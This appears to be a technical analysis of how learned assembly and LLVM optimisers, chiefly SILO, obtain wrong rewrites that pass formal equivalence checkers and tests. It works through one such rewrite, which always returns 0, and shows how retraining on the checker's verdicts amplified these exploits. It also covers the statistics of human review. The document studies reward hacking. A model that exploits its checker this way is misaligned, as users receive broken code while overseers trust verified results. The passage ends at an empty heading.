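| 6 | `movzbl 0x1(%rdi), %edx` | loads the second character into edx |
| 7 | `cmpb $0xd, %dl` | compares it with a carriage return |
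| 8 | `sete %al` | sets the result to 1 if they are equal |
| 9 | `cmpb $0xa, %dl` | compares the second character with a line feed |
| 10 | `sete %dl` | sets edx to 1 if they are equal, otherwise to 0 |
| 11 | `orl %edx, %eax` | makes the result 1 if either comparison succeeded |
| 12 | `movzbl %al, %eax` | clears everything above the lowest byte |
| 13 | `retq` | returns the result |

SILO's rewrite consists of lines 1, 2, 3, 5 and 13. It still compares the first character with a full stop and has the jump, but the jump now leads to the next line, so the program reaches the final `retq` whether it jumps or not. Only line 1 changes eax, setting it to 0, so the rewrite returns 0 for every input.

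A full stop followed by a carriage return is a counterexample, although both checkers reported "Equivalent: yes". The old program jumps at line 3, finds the carriage return at line 7 and returns 1, while the new one returns 0. A full stop followed by a line feed is another counterexample. A mail program that relied on the rewritten function would never recognise the end of a message.

### Why the tests missed the error

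SILO's test cases came from a modified version of STOKE's tools. According to the STOKE README, the simplest generator puts random values in the registers and then in the memory that the program reads. This generator has trouble with programs that contain both branches and memory reads, and `smtp_is_end` has both.

If every byte is equally likely, the first character is a full stop in 1 test out of 256, and the second is a carriage return or a line feed in 2 out of 256. A random test therefore has a 1 in 32,768 chance of exposing the error. With the 1,024 tests that STOKE's tutorial generates, the chance of exposing it is about 3 per cent. An even chance would require nearly 23,000 tests.

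Tests that cover every path could still miss the error. STOKE's other main test generator works through a program symbolically and creates a few tests for each path. On the path through line 6, the first character must be a full stop, but the second can be anything because lines 7 to 12 contain no further branches. If the generator picks the second character at random, each test on this path has only a 1 in 128 chance of exposing the error.

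The cost function makes the problem worse. In 255 of 256 random tests, both programs execute the same four instructions (lines 1 to 4 of the old program), so their execution costs are equal. Nearly all of the rewrite's advantage comes from the part of the cost that counts every instruction, whether or not the tests execute it. Shypula and colleagues included this part to penalise useless instructions that are never executed. It also rewards deleting useful code that the tests rarely reach, and the tests are unlikely to detect such deletions.

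### Why both checkers missed it

Shypula and colleagues removed the jump and its label from the rewrite. This didn't change what the rewrite does, since the jump led to the next line anyway, but both checkers now correctly reported that the rewrite was not equivalent to the original program. The version without the jump is also shorter, so a search for efficient code alone would favour it. The jump remained in SILO's output because the checkers rejected the version without it.

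The checkers could evidently detect that smtp_is_end sometimes returns a value other than 0, because otherwise the data filtering should have discarded the function as trivial. The failure seems to involve the form of the rewrite.

The log of the second checker, which compares programs path by path, points to a possible explanation. The old program has two paths, one that returns at line 4 and one that continues to line 13. In the rewrite, the same instructions run whether or not the jump is taken, and the log lists both cases as a single path. Suppose the checker described this path by the condition "the jump was not taken". It would then compare the old program's longer path, on which the first character must be a full stop, with a path on which it must be something else. No input meets both conditions, so the solver would correctly answer "unsatisfiable", and the checker would mark the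 pair as verified without comparing the programs on the real counterexample.

This would explain why the error disappears along with the jump, but it is only a guess from the log. Shypula and colleagues believe the checkers struggle with some forms of branching but do not establish the cause. They also contacted the second checker's developers about the problems they found.

Requiring two checkers to agree helps most when they fail independently. If each missed one wrong rewrite in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. But SILO's checkers were far from independent. The second, published as *pldi19 equivalence checker*, is based on STOKE, according to its README. It also contains a bounded validator, and several lines in the printed log begin with "[bv]", which suggests that SILO used this part. If so, the two checkers were largely versions of the same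 program, and a shared error in how they handle jumps would lead both to accept the same wrong rewrites.

The same README calls the bounded validator unsound, meaning that it can accept programs that differ, and recommends using it to find out whether two programs are *not* equivalent. *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (Churchill, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) had similarly proposed using a bounded check to guide the search for faster code and a separate, sound check to ensure that the result is correct. If SILO used the second checker's bounded validator as well, it relied on bounded checks both to guide the search and to check the result.

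The more thorough method takes too much compute for a training loop that has to check a constant stream of rewrites. The README mentions benchmarks that needed 1,000 CPU-hours each. It is also unclear whether that method would have caught this error. The loop bound can't have caused it, because smtp_is_end contains no loop.

### Why optimisation finds such errors

Few programmers would write a jump to the next line, so a checker bug triggered only by such a jump could remain for years without doing harm. An optimiser proposes a huge number of rewrites, including many that no programmer would write, and keeps those that pass. Even if the checker passes only a very small fraction of the incorrect rewrites, they can make up much of the optimiser's output.

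An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that out of every 1,000 rewrites the model samples, 1 is correct and faster, and 500 are wrong but faster. The other 499 do not assemble or are no faster, so they can be ignored. Suppose also that the checker accepts every correct rewrite and 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones. It then accepts 1 correct rewrite and, on average, 0.5 wrong ones. The false-accept share is 0.5 out of 1.5, or one third, even though the checker rejects 99.9 per cent of the wrong rewrites.

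In general, if *g* is the fraction of samples that are correct and faster, *w* the fraction that are wrong and cheaper, and *m* the miss rate, then

```
false-accept share = w × m / (g + w × m)
```

Halving the miss rate in the example still leaves a share of 20 per cent. To bring that share down to 1 per cent, the checker would have to miss no more than about one wrong rewrite in 50,000.

A rate of 1 good rewrite in 1,000 is plausible for a model like SILO. Shypula and colleagues also trained a model with a different method, REINFORCE, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its samples during training were both correct and faster. A better model proposes far fewer wrong rewrites. When Ueyama and Shinagawa asked GPT-6 Astra to shorten blocks of assembly, their checker proved 714 of the rewrites equivalent and refuted 41. At that rate, a checker with a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would produce fewer than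 one false accept per 10,000 accepted rewrites. But they did not train the model on their checker's verdicts, so training had not pushed it towards the kinds of errors that the checker misses.

Ranking rewrites by efficiency also favours wrong ones, because they can leave out work that a correct rewrite has to do. One of SILO's correct rewrites reduces the function popEntry from eight instructions to six by subtracting 1 from a number directly in memory, instead of loading the number, subtracting 1 and storing the result. Its wrong rewrite of smtp_is_end deletes the branch, which reduces that function from twelve instructions to four.

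The difference matters whenever a system picks the best of several candidates. In its final evaluation, SILO produced ten rewrites of each function, and Shypula and colleagues reported the best result. If the ten include both a correct rewrite and a false accept, the false accept will often be the faster one.

### What retraining adds

The calculation so far treats the model as fixed, but SILO's training loop adds every accepted rewrite to the training data, including the wrong ones. In smtp_is_end, for example, the loop replaces the correct gcc version with one that always returns 0, and the model then learns to produce this shorter version when given the unoptimised code.

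Training raises the false-accept share only if false accepts increase faster than correct improvements. The next table continues the invented example. After each round of retraining, correct improvements double and wrong rewrites that pass the checker quadruple, while the total number of wrong but more efficient samples stays at 500 per 1,000.

| Rounds of retraining | Correct and faster, per 1,000 samples | Wrong but accepted, per 1,000 samples | Miss rate | False-accept share |
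|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.6% | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 6.4% | 80% |

The miss rate rises 64-fold across the rows, although the checker stays the same. A miss rate is an average over the errors the optimiser makes, and retraining shifts those errors towards the ones the checker accepts. A miss rate measured on ordinary bugs, or on the model's output before training, can therefore be far lower than the miss rate on its output afterwards.

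False accepts are likely to spread faster than real improvements. A real improvement often depends on details of the function, such as which registers are free. Deleting the code behind a branch is much simpler, and the model can try it on any function with a suitable branch. The model may also easily make this mistake in the first place, because it writes code one piece at a time and only has to stop too early.

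Wrong rewrites are also harder to replace. Shypula and colleagues describe SILO as training only on the best version of each function found so far. A correct rewrite can therefore replace a wrong one only if it runs faster, which is difficult when the wrong one leaves out most of the computation.

SILO's results are consistent with this. The model learned exploits that it could apply to functions it had never trained on. Human review of the test set found that correct improvements rose from 1.0 to 5.9 per cent of functions between the first training stage and the finished model, about sixfold, while false accepts rose from 0.2 to 2.4 per cent, about twelvefold. The second ratio is rough because 0.2 per cent is only about six functions.

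Human review had helped to choose the finished model. Shypula and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every 1,000 steps and tested the copies on a sample of 329 validation functions. They picked the copy with the most improvements that passed both the automatic checks and a manual check. This method favours copies that find many correct rewrites, but it doesn't penalise a copy for also producing wrong ones. The reviewers' rejections also didn't remove anything from the training data.

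### SILO and REINFORCE

Shypula and colleagues trained a second model on the same data with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. It starts from the same pretrained model and uses the same kind of checks. Every rewrite gets a score, and lower is better. The score is the rewrite's cost, plus 50,000 if it fails the checks and 100 for each output bit that differs from the original, up to a maximum of 100,000. Training makes a rewrite more likely if its score is better than the average for the last 256 rewrites of the same function, and less likely if it is worse.

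REINFORCE found very few improvements and did not learn SILO's exploits. On the validation sample, it improved the same five or six functions throughout training, while SILO's total kept growing. On the test set, it correctly improved 0.9 per cent of functions, slightly fewer than the pretrained model it had started from.

Shypula and colleagues attribute this mainly to how rare successes are and how easily a tiny change in a program's text can break it. REINFORCE learns from a successful rewrite only when it samples it, whereas SILO stores the rewrite and can train on it many times. An experiment with only 25 small bit-manipulation puzzles illustrates the difference. REINFORCE found improvements for three puzzles during training, but its final model could reproduce only one. SILO found improvements for two, and its final model could reproduce both.

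Because SILO stores successes, it can build on a rare good rewrite, but it also preserves a rare false accept. REINFORCE isn't a safe alternative, because a wrong rewrite that passes the checks avoids the 50,000-point penalty and is rewarded just like a real improvement. Shypula and colleagues also trained REINFORCE much more cautiously, scaling its learning rate by a factor of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for SILO, to keep training stable. A version of REINFORCE that explored more successfully might well have found the same exploit.

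## How many of the verified rewrites did human reviewers reject?

SILO produced a faster rewrite that passed the tests and both checkers for about 260 of its 3,129 test functions. When Shypula and colleagues reviewed these rewrites by hand, they confirmed an improvement for about 185 functions and rejected the other 75 or so. About 29 per cent of the rewrites that passed the automated checks were therefore false accepts.

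This result comes from the second of two reviews. For the paper's first version, in September 2021, Shypula and colleagues reviewed a quarter of the test set and scaled up what they found. For the April 2022 revision, they reviewed every improvement that the automatic checks had reported, and SILO's corrected result fell from 6.2 to 5.9 per cent of the test set.

| Model | Passed the automatic checks | Correct, 2021 estimate | Correct, 2022 full review |
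|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| REINFORCE | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SILO | 8.3% | 6.2% | 5.9% |

The pretrained model had only learned to imitate gcc. Human review also narrows SILO's lead over REINFORCE. SILO improved about nine times as many functions by the automatic checks alone, but between six and seven times as many after the full review.

### From percentages to counts

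The counts above come from the published percentages, which are rounded to one decimal place. On a test set of 3,129 functions, a tenth of a percentage point is about three functions, so each percentage could match several counts. The next table lists every count that rounds to the 2022 figures.

| Model | Functions accepted | Functions upheld | Functions rejected | False-accept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
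| Pretrained model | 36–39 | 30–32 | 4–9 | 11–23% |
| REINFORCE | 27–29 | 27–29 | 0–2 | 0–7% |
| SILO | 259–261 | 184–186 | 73–77 | 28–30% |

Rounding hardly affects SILO's share, but it makes the pretrained model's share uncertain by a factor of two. It could also hide one or two rejections for REINFORCE, since 29 accepted functions and 27 upheld ones both round to 0.9 per cent.

These figures count functions, and a function can have several accepted rewrites. Shypula and colleagues reviewed all the accepted rewrites among SILO's ten candidates for each function, but they don't say how they counted a function with both a correct accepted rewrite and a faster wrong one. If the correct one was enough for the function to count as improved, then the 75 rejected functions had no correct accepted rewrites. In that case, an automatic pipeline, which would install the fastest accepted rewrite, would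 run wrong code for those 75 functions and some of the 185, so 29 per cent underestimates how often it would go wrong.

### Scaling up from a quarter of the test set

The automatic checks had already run on the whole test set, so in 2021 the proportion of functions that passed was known exactly. Only the fraction of those that were really correct had to come from the sample. Suppose that *A* of the *N* test functions have an accepted improvement. Suppose also that the reviewed quarter contains *a* of these, and that the reviewers uphold *u*. If the quarter is a random one, *u*/*a* is an estimate of the fraction upheld overall, and

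```
corrected result = (A / N) × (u / a)
```

*A*/*N* is 8.3 per cent and the corrected result is 6.2 per cent, so the reviewers must have upheld about three quarters of the rewrites they saw. A quarter of the test set would contain about 65 of the 260 accepted functions, so they upheld roughly 49 and rejected about 16.

Using the known total in the formula above roughly halves the uncertainty compared with simply dividing the 49 upheld functions by the 782 in the quarter. The simpler method also gives about 6 per cent, but its result depends on how many accepted functions happen to fall into the quarter as well as on how many of them are wrong.

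A 95% confidence interval expresses the remaining uncertainty. If someone repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The usual calculation assumes that the sample is a tiny fraction of the population. Here the reviewers saw a quarter of all the accepted functions, so the estimate is less uncertain than that calculation implies. The finite-population correction, given for example in Runestone Academy's *Choice of Procedures for Analyzing One Proportion*, reduces the standard error accordingly. The standard error falls to zero when the sample is the whole population.

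```
fraction upheld            6.2 / 8.3                    = 0.747
standard error             sqrt(0.747 × 0.253 / 65)     = 0.054
finite-population factor   sqrt((260 - 65) / (260 - 1)) = 0.868
corrected standard error   0.054 × 0.868                = 0.047
95% interval, fraction     0.747 ± 1.96 × 0.047         = 0.655 to 0.839
95% interval, test set     8.3% × (0.655 to 0.839)      = 5.4% to 7.0%
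```

The full review's 5.9 per cent lies well inside this interval. If 75 of the 260 accepted functions are wrong, a random sample of 65 would contain about 19 wrong ones on average, and usually between 13 and 25, so finding 16 is unsurprising.

The interval looks narrow because it describes the correct improvements. For the false accepts, the same sample gives a share of 16 to 34 per cent, or between 42 and 90 functions. That was enough to show that SILO had a serious problem, but it left the size of the problem uncertain by a factor of two. Shypula and colleagues would have had to review about 138 of the 260 accepted functions to know the share to within five percentage points, according to the sample-size formula in sampling slides from the University of Maryland (2025). Since that is more than half of the functions, it would make sense to review them all.

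The calculation relies on a normal approximation, the assumption that results from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. The approximation works poorly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. The interval above is therefore probably a little too narrow. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, describe an exact method for samples drawn without replacement from a finite population, as this one was. The choice of method makes little difference with 16 rejections and 49 functions upheld, but it matters a great deal when there are no rejections.

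### How the quarter was chosen

All of this assumes that the reviewers chose their quarter of the test set at random, but the 2021 version doesn't say how they chose it. They might have shuffled the test set first or taken the first quarter of a file.

The difference could matter because functions from one project tend to resemble each other. Shypula and colleagues removed functions whose text was identical except for the name, but near-copies may have remained. If SILO's branch-deleting exploit works on one function in a project, it may well work on similar ones too. A quarter made up of whole projects could therefore have a very different rate of false accepts from the rest.

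As an extreme case, suppose the accepted functions come in groups of five, and the rewrites in each group are either all correct or all wrong. Reviewing 65 functions then provides only as much information as reviewing 13 independent ones, and the interval widens from 5.4–7.0 per cent to about 4.5–7.9 per cent. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related test questions, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value less often than they should have.

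The later result doesn't show whether the quarter was random, since a badly drawn sample can also give an accurate estimate. The full review isn't an independent test of the first estimate either, because the same team did both, the full review includes the functions in the original quarter, and the reviewers may have become stricter in the meantime. If they kept their earlier verdicts, they upheld about 75 per cent of the accepted functions in the quarter reviewed first and 70 per cent in the rest, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

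### No rejections for REINFORCE

REINFORCE's result was 0.9 per cent before and after human review in both versions of the paper. The 2021 figure was very weak evidence that REINFORCE avoids false positives.

REINFORCE had about 28 accepted functions in total, so a quarter of the test set would have contained about seven. A single rejection among seven would have lowered the published result to 0.8 per cent, so the reviewers evidently found none. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, explain how to interpret such a result. They were writing about small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, but the mathematics is the same. If a fraction *π* of accepted rewrites is wrong, the chance that *n* independently chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of *π* at which this chance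 falls to 5 per cent:

```
upper limit = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

For seven rewrites, the limit is 35 per cent. An exact calculation, which accounts for there being only 28 accepted functions, lowers it to 29 per cent, or eight of the 28. If eight were wrong, a random seven would still all be correct 6.5 per cent of the time, so the sample can't rule out eight. SILO's false-accept share was also 29 per cent, so the 2021 human review could not rule out that REINFORCE's accepted rewrites were wrong as often as SILO's.

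The full review is much stronger evidence. If the reviewers rejected none of the 28 and made no mistakes, REINFORCE had no false accepts on this test set, and this result has no sampling error. The 28 are still only a sample of the functions a user might want to optimise, so the upper limit on the false-accept rate for other functions is 10 per cent. If rounding hides two rejections among 29 functions, that limit rises to 20 per cent.

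The normal approximation fails here because, with no rejections, the estimated standard error is zero. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 0 and seems to show that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the approximation in this way and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives sensible results when the observed rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. For zero rejections out of 28, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 12 per cent.

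REINFORCE's accepted rewrites seem to have been more reliable than SILO's. If 29 per cent of them were wrong on average, the chance of finding none among 28 would be about 1 in 14,000. Even the chance of two rejections among 29 would be well under 1 per cent. These calculations treat each function as a separate trial, which may overstate the evidence because the model kept improving the same five or six validation functions throughout training.

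The result is weak evidence that the checkers are reliable, however, since the same two accepted wrong rewrites for about 75 of SILO's functions. When reviewers find no errors in one optimiser's verified rewrites, that doesn't show the checker will be reliable for another optimiser.

Showing that the false-accept share is low takes many more reviews. To put the upper limit below 1 per cent, reviewers would have to examine 299 accepted rewrites and find no errors. If they upheld all 714 rewrites that Ueyama and Shinagawa's checker proved equivalent in 2026, the limit would be 0.4 per cent.

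### What the reviewers did

For the full review, two of the paper's authors each examined over 80 per cent of the reported improvements, and a single author examined the rest. Shypula and colleagues do not report how often the two reviewers disagreed, so there is no direct evidence of how reliable their judgments were. The results table in the 2022 paper still labels the human-reviewed figures as an "expected" proportion. This is probably left over from the first version, since according to the text the authors checked all the reported improvements.

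Reviewers can err in both directions, but they seem more likely to uphold a wrong rewrite than to reject a correct one, because they can confirm a rejection with a counterexample but have no such test for an approval. The authors also had an interest in a high success rate, although they still rejected more than a quarter of their own results. If they missed one in ten of the functions whose accepted rewrites were wrong, the true number would be about 83 instead of 75, and the false-accept share would be 32 per cent.

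It is also unclear which standard of correctness the reviewers applied. The checkers' standard sometimes ignored the heap, so a reviewer who used it could accept a rewrite that omits a necessary heap write. A reviewer who asked what the function's callers need would reject that rewrite. Only the second kind of review can detect live-out sets that are too small.

The reviewers looked only for false accepts. They did not examine rewrites that the automatic checks had refused, or rewrites that were no faster than gcc's -O3 version. This limits what the audit can measure:

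- It gives no count of false rejects. Some of SILO's refused rewrites may have been correct and faster, for example where a checker ran out of time, so 5.9 per cent may understate how many functions SILO really improved.
- It gives no miss rate, because that requires knowing how many of SILO's 31,290 candidates for the test set were wrong and refused.
- The 29 per cent applies only to accepted rewrites that beat gcc. Where SILO simply reproduced gcc's code, there was little to get wrong, so the share among everything the checkers passed is probably lower.

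Human judgment influenced these results before the test-set review, because a manual check of 329 validation functions helped decide which saved copy of each model to evaluate. Those functions came from different projects than the test set, so the choice didn't give the models an unfair advantage on the test. But with only 329 functions, a copy of SILO that succeeded at the same rate as the chosen copy did on the test set would have about 19 correct improvements, so chance could decide between two copies that differed by two or three.

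Without human reviewers, a team would have had to choose a copy by the automatic results alone. Because an exploit counts as a success in those results, the team might have picked a copy that had learned more exploits and had a false-accept share above 29 per cent.

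## What is known about false accepts in other optimisers that use formal checkers?

Shypula and colleagues put SILO's false-accept share at 29 per cent by reading every rewrite that passed. Other teams that have built optimisers around formal checkers mostly report how many rewrites the checker accepted, not how many of those were wrong. The evidence on false accepts in their systems consists of a hand check with no error count, the reactions of compiler maintainers, a remark about "a couple" of wrong verdicts, and one false-acceptance rate whose meaning is unclear.

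### Reading Souper's optimisations by hand

Souper isn't a learned optimiser, but its developers describe their checks on its output in unusual detail. It works on loop-free fragments of LLVM's intermediate representation that compute a single integer, and it treats any value read from memory as an unknown input, so neither a loop bound nor aliasing can cause a false accept. When used to compile LLVM itself, Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimisations and applied them 85,000 times.

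Sasnauskas and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Souper's optimisations by hand and posted optimisations online for LLVM's developers to see. They also cross-checked Souper's optimisations with Alive, the forerunner of Alive2. Alive has its own formal description of LLVM's instructions, so it can catch mistakes that Souper's checker would repeat. SILO's two checkers gave much less of this protection because one was based on the other.

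Souper's developers do not say how they chose the optimisations they read or how many were wrong, so their review does not show what share were false accepts. They call Souper a research-quality optimiser that "may well harbor exciting bugs".

Some programs misbehaved after Souper optimised them. In one case the cause was a wrong answer from Z3, whose developers quickly fixed the bug. Soundness bugs in a solver can therefore affect the output of a real optimiser.

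Other failures came from undefined behaviour. Suppose a program contains an 8-bit addition *x* + 1 that may wrap around, and an LLVM step that runs before Souper wrongly marks it as never overflowing. The mark does no harm until a later step relies on it, as Souper does when it replaces the test *x* + 1 > *x* with "true". For *x* = 127 the sum wraps to −128, so the test is false in the original program but true in the optimised one. Souper's rewrite is a valid refinement of the code it received, but the finished program is wrong.

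The same thing happens when the program itself has undefined behaviour that LLVM had previously compiled harmlessly. Several standard benchmarks misbehaved until Sasnauskas and colleagues stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour. Some of LLVM's own tests failed even then, and the researchers attribute those failures to undefined behaviour in LLVM's code. A reviewer who reads rewrites one at a time would pass many of these cases, even though a tester who runs the finished program would count them as errors.

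### Compiler maintainers as reviewers

Compiler developers can also use Souper as a source of ideas. Its developers extracted 15,846 distinct code fragments from the Windows kernel, and Souper found a more efficient version of 935 of them within a one-minute time limit. Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler could already perform many of these optimisations. From the rest, the team picked 40 that would apply often, rewrote each by hand in a general form, verified it with Alive and added it to the compiler. To reach the compiler, a false accept by Souper would have had to go unnoticed during the rewriting and then pass Alive's check as well.

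Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Missed Peephole Optimizations*, use language models for the same purpose. A peephole optimisation replaces a short sequence of instructions with a better one. Their system, Lampo, takes sequences that LLVM can't improve, prompts a language model for a better version and checks the result with Alive2. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, Lampo sends it to the model and requests another version, up to two times. Each sequence comes from code without branches, so the loop bound doesn't matter here.

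One of the sequences Lampo improved raises an unsigned number to at least 1, doubles it, and then raises the result to at least 16. The first step is unnecessary because it only changes 0, which becomes 16 either way. A reviewer can confirm this in seconds, which is rarely true of the whole assembly functions that SILO rewrote.

The team reported 26 optimisations to LLVM. Maintainers had confirmed 15 of them, including six that LLVM now performs, and declined two. One report was a duplicate and eight were still waiting for confirmation. Maintainers declined the two for reasons unrelated to correctness. One belonged in a later stage of the compiler, and the other would have prevented more valuable optimisations.

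The maintainers therefore ruled on 17 finds and rejected none as wrong. By the formula for zero rejections, the false-accept share could still be as high as 16 per cent. This limit assumes that the 17 were a random selection, but Xu and colleagues analysed Lampo's finds before reporting any and could have dropped wrong ones then. They also found a bug in Alive2 but do not say whether it produced false accepts.

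Maintainers mainly want to know whether an optimisation is worth having. For example, one of Souper's suggestions was correct and saved an instruction, but it conflicted with LLVM's conventions for the preferred form of an expression, and LLVM would have reversed the change. For correctness, maintainers rely on the Alive2 proofs that contributors attach to their proposals. A reviewer who sees such a proof has less reason to look for a counterexample, so the human check isn't independent of the automatic one.

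Maintainers also accept wrong rules. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-VeriOpt* that InstCombine, LLVM's main collection of peephole optimisations, quite commonly produces code that Alive2 can prove invalid, and that many bug reports about this remain open. People wrote and reviewed InstCombine's rules, though some of the rules may be older than Alive2.

This kind of review would be hard to transfer to a learned optimiser. A maintainer reads a rule once, and the compiler then applies it in every program. A learned optimiser produces a new rewrite for each function, and usually nobody reads it.

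### Alive2 as a training reward

LLM-VeriOpt resembles SILO more closely, because its training depends on the checker's verdicts. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to optimise functions in LLVM's intermediate representation. They first used InstCombine's output as the model answer. The basic reward for a rewrite was

```
reward = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b
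```

Here *t* is 1 if the output has the right format, *a* is 1 if Alive2 accepts the rewrite, *m* is 1 if the rewrite is identical to InstCombine's version, and *b* measures how similar the two texts are, from 0 to 1. A wrong rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1.9 if Alive2 refutes it and 2.9 if Alive2 accepts it. InstCombine's own version scores 4, so at this stage a false accept never gets the highest reward.

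The final stage of training drops the comparison with InstCombine. A rewrite is now rewarded only if Alive2 accepts it and its estimated running time is shorter than that of the unoptimised function, and the reward grows with the speedup. The estimate adds up the times of all the instructions, including those that rarely run, so deleting a rarely used branch increases the reward, as it did for SILO. But Fang and colleagues cap the reward at the 80th percentile of InstCombine's speedups on the training data, so leaving out more of the computation beyond that point doesn't increase it.

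The table shows Alive2's verdicts on the 4,386 test functions before and after training. The counts for the trained model fall 11 short of the total.

| Outcome | Untrained model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, function changed | 720 | 3,873 |
| Accepted, copy of the input | 2,490 | 67 |
| Refuted | 185 | 237 |
| Not valid code | 927 | 132 |
| Undecided | 64 | 66 |

Among the changed functions on which Alive2 reached a verdict, the refuted fraction fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent. These counts don't establish whether the model learned to write correct code or whether its errors shifted to places where Alive2 doesn't detect them.

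Few cases were undecided partly because of how the functions were chosen. Fang and colleagues left out long functions and trained only on those for which Alive2 could prove InstCombine's version correct. They built the test set in much the same way. Lopes and colleagues got a proof for only 22 per cent of the changed functions in complete real programs.

Fang and colleagues found "a couple examples" in the test set where the checker, Alive2, "gets the answer wrong", probably because of its limited analysis of loops. They seem to mean false accepts, since they add that better support for loops would improve soundness. They call such cases very rare, but don't report an exact count, how many rewrites they inspected, or Alive2's loop bound or time limit. Two errors would be 0.05 per cent of the inspected rewrites if they had read all 3,873 that were changed and accepted, and 10 per cent if they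 had read 20.

### Has the model learned to exploit Alive2?

Several features of LLM-VeriOpt make an exploit like SILO's less likely. Early training makes the model's answers more like InstCombine's, and the reward ceiling limits what the model can gain by deleting code. Alive2's best-known weakness is in checking loops, which InstCombine's rewrites rarely restructure. The final model also writes only one version of each function, so no later step can favour false accepts by picking the fastest of several candidates.

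The rewrites that Fang and colleagues print are correct when checked by hand. In one of them, InstCombine reduces a function to the constant −159, while the model leaves seven arithmetic instructions that compute the same value. Dividing 160 by 11 leaves a remainder of 6, subtracting 2 gives 4, and adding 6 gives 10. Dividing 11 by 10 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 4 by that 1 leaves a remainder of 0. Adding this 0 to 1 − 160 gives −159. However, Fang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate strengths and weaknesses in performance, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the model is wrong.

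Other details suggest the opposite. Fang and colleagues removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, so that it would explore more aggressively. In the final stage, the model picked up techniques that InstCombine doesn't use, such as merging away unnecessary branches. They attribute one such technique to learning "from the reward function and Alive-correctness alone". A reward that can teach the model useful techniques missing from its examples can also teach it a wrong one that Alive2 accepts.

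A problem on SILO's scale still looks unlikely. If 29 per cent of the 3,873 rewrites were wrong, Alive2 would have accepted about 1,120 wrong rewrites and refuted 237, missing more than four in five of the model's errors. A share of one or two per cent is much more plausible, and it could not be detected from the published counts.

Some later systems use Alive2 mainly to accept or reject a model's output. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model that tries again whenever Alive2 rejects its output. According to the paper's conclusion, correctness is "enforced as a control mechanism rather than learned implicitly". This enforcement is only as reliable as Alive2's verdict, and each retry is another chance for the model to produce a wrong rewrite that Alive2 accepts.

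### Vectorised loops

LLM-Vectorizer works on a harder kind of rewrite, vectorisation, which changes a loop so that each instruction processes several array elements at once. A bounded checker therefore has to unroll many iterations of the original loop to compare the two versions properly.

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* that Alive2 accepts 38.2 per cent of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs. Fang and colleagues also give 38 per cent, but describe it as a share of the language model's attempts. The two descriptions agree only if the model made one attempt per program. Neither account separates refuted rewrites from undecided ones or mentions human review of the accepted ones. Fang and colleagues say that formal checking exposed many faulty rewrites that had passed tests.

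The acceptance rate affects how many false accepts to expect, although it doesn't measure them. Suppose that Alive2 misses learned optimisers' errors at the rate suggested by Lopes and colleagues' test on known LLVM bugs, with seven false accepts for every 29 refuted rewrites. LLM-VeriOpt's 237 refuted rewrites would then imply about 57 false accepts, or 1.5 per cent of the changed functions that Alive2 accepted. For LLM-Vectorizer, the same calculation would give 39 per cent of accepted programs if Alive2 had refuted every program it didn't accept.

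The second figure is surely too high, because some of the programs that weren't accepted will have been correct but undecidable for Alive2. The first could be too low, because training on a checker's verdicts can raise the checker's miss rate.

### T-LLM's false-acceptance rate

T-LLM Compiler, which Fazel, Gamage and colleagues released in August 2026, is the only other optimiser with an explicit error rate. According to Ye and colleagues, it pairs CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, with a language model that acts as a judge, and its reported false-acceptance rate is 33.8 per cent. This rate may not measure the same thing as SILO's 29 per cent, although the two numbers are close.

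Ye and colleagues don't give the denominator for their 33.8 per cent rate, so it could be a false-accept share, like SILO's, or a miss rate. It would be a miss rate if they use "false acceptance rate" as it is used in biometrics, where the term is standard and means the fraction of impostors that a system lets in. *KernelAudit* (2026), which examines checkers for GPU code, reports the false-accept share and the miss rate separately.

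The choice makes a large difference. Take 1,000 invented rewrites, a miss rate of 33.8 per cent and a checker that accepts every correct rewrite:

| Correct rewrites | Wrong rewrites | False accepts | False-accept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 68 | 8% |
| 500 | 500 | 169 | 25% |
| 200 | 800 | 270 | 57% |

Ye and colleagues also don't say whether CBMC or the language model made the errors. If a rewrite has to satisfy both, both were wrong on every false accept. If the language model decides only the cases that CBMC can't, most of the false accepts may come from the language model. Suppose CBMC correctly refuted half of the wrong rewrites and left the other half to the language model. An overall miss rate of 33.8 per cent would then mean that the language model accepted about two thirds of the wrong rewrites it judged. In that case, the result would be a warning about using language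 models as judges, with almost no bearing on solver-based checking.

It also matters how the accepted rewrites were found to be wrong. People might have read them, or further tests might have exposed them, though tests would miss some errors. Without these details, the 33.8 per cent shows that a system with a formal checker can accept many wrong rewrites, but it doesn't support SILO's figure for SMT-based checkers in particular.

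### GPU optimisers

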